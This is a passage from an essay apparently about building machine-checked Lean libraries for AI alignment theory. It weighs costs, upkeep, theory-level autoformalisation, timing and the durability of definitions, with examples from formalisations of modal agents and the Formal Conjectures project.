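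The rate of 60 lines an hour may be too low for current models. Duclaux and colleagues wrote about 159,000 lines in two months, which at that rate would have taken one person 2,650 hours, or more than sixteen months. They don't report how many hours people spent supervising, so we can't calculate a new rate.

Line count is also a poor measure of work. About 96,000 of the 159,000 lines prove one fact needed for the bounded Löb theorem: if the system has a proof of some length, it also has a reasonably short proof that this proof exists. That part has commits on only five days, while the matches between the twelve bots took 20,000 lines and have commits on eight days.

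The 60-line rate also comes from a subject with textbooks to follow and good support in mathlib. A new library needs more time for choosing definitions and checking that they mean the right thing. If two people each spent an hour per item on 30 definitions and statements, that would add 60 hours and double the estimate.

#### Upkeep

Lean and mathlib change every few weeks, and old proofs break. *Lean Pool* (Ilin 2026) describes an archive of 211 finished Lean projects that AI agents keep up to date. One upgrade broke 100 of the 143 projects in the archive at the time, and another broke only three of 148. Agents did most of the repairs. Ilin says AI wrote all but one page of the paper, so the figures deserve some caution.

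A library of modal agents would probably depend on FormalizedFormalLogic's *ProvabilityLogic*, a Lean package with 17 dependencies of its own. A collection of mostly statements has fewer proofs to break, but an upgrade can change what a statement means without causing an error. The sanity-check lemmas should catch some of these changes.

### Whole theories instead of single statements

A conjecture about whole numbers can be stated almost directly in Lean. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests language models on conjectures about integer sequences, says the risk of misstating them is low because they need so few definitions. A theorem about agents often needs several layers of definitions before it can be stated.

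Min and colleagues call the larger job theory-level autoformalisation: translating a theory's axioms, definitions, notation, lemmas and proofs together into one library. They illustrate it with Euclidean geometry. The lowest layer has points and basic relations, such as lying on the same side of a line. The next defines angles and triangles, and another adds notation, lemmas and tactics. Pythagoras's theorem can be stated only on top of these layers. The best method they cite translates 71.4% of the statements in the top layer, but people had built everything underneath. They say no existing method had attempted the lower layers.

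Other projects from 2026 have gone further, with AI agents mechanising whole textbooks and Wei and colleagues doing much the same for asymptotic statistics. But the definitions in these projects could come from established texts. For modal agents, Saitou and Noguchi had already built the lowest layers, so Duclaux and colleagues could add agents on top. In infra-Bayesianism, people still have to choose among basic definitions, and every later theorem will depend on their choices.

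Min and colleagues also give a practical reason to use general-purpose models to formalize alignment theory, most of which is outside mathlib. On a geometry benchmark that is also outside mathlib, a model trained specifically to translate mathematics into Lean scored 0%, while the general model it was based on scored 20.6%.

### Starting now or waiting

The best evidence for starting now comes from older statements in *Formal Conjectures*. Its team froze a set of 100 open problems, and initial runs with three AI systems on modest budgets solved none. Seventeen now count as solved, 13 of them with formal proofs. Three of the others had already been settled in the literature. The collection also included the Jacobian conjecture before anyone found the counterexample, so people could check the counterexample against a statement that nobody had written to fit it.

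Writing a statement formally can also reveal missing conditions before any prover has proved it. Erdős problem 978 was originally, in effect, the question of whether a polynomial takes infinitely many values not divisible by certain high powers. Attempts to write this in Lean showed that the question needed several extra conditions, which the Erdős Problems website now includes. Theories with fewer readers than the Erdős problems probably have more gaps like this.

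#### Will the work get cheaper?

Machine-checking proofs will almost certainly get cheaper. Min and colleagues note that people needed a year and a half to mechanise the prime number theorem, while an AI-assisted project mechanised a stronger version in three weeks. Suppose that a library costs 7,000 dollars now and will cost half as much in a year. Waiting saves 3,500 dollars, so it makes sense to build now only if a year's use is worth more than that. A year's use of a long proof that nobody is waiting for is probably worth less.

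It makes sense to write the statements first and leave the laborious proofs until somebody needs them. Models already draft statements easily, but people still have to decide what each definition should mean, which takes most of the effort. Better provers won't reduce that effort much, and researchers can use the resulting definitions immediately in their work on paper.

#### Will the definitions last?

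Many of the statements in a machine-checked library of alignment theory will later be replaced. The Alignment Research Center has already replaced its no-coincidence conjecture for circuits twice. But an abandoned version may still have been worth writing in Lean, because a prover might have found its flaw sooner.

The library can keep old versions instead of replacing them. *Formal Conjectures* never edits its frozen sets and puts corrections in the next release. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) organises a Lean library for economics and computation around individual research papers, so results stay close to their published form. AI writes the Lean, and people check that it matches the papers. Either arrangement would suit a field whose researchers use words like "agent" in different ways.

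A more serious worry is that people will use a poor definition because it is already in the library. If the result about CupodBot becomes well known, others may adopt its way of counting proof length without asking whether it suits their problem. The library could include rival definitions and theorems comparing them. These comparisons need care, because a difference can be as easy to miss as the one between Rosser's version of provability and the standard one.

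Labels can also mislead readers about what has been proved. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) mechanises the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximising expected utility. It claims to provide "a rigorous foundation for AI alignment", and a comment in its code reads "The AI avoids catastrophic outcomes". Lean does not check comments, and the theorem does not determine which outcomes are catastrophic.

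#### Do researchers want certainty?

Many theorists care more about why a result holds than about whether a computer accepts it. A proof that nobody understands may show that a theorem is true but won't suggest a better definition. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) distinguishes writing Lean that explains each step of an argument to human readers from writing code that only verifies the final statement. It favours the first, but agents without guidance mostly produce the second.

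A library can partly meet this objection if people only need to read a small part of it. Duclaux and colleagues base their results on ten definitions, which they collect in a single introductory file. Min and colleagues say that people can use each other's theorems without checking every detail, which matters when collaborators include AI systems that nobody fully trusts.

This helps researchers rely on a theorem more than it helps them understand it. Someone who wants to know why two bounded FairBots cooperate will learn more from a paragraph about Löb's theorem than from the 96,000 lines that support it.
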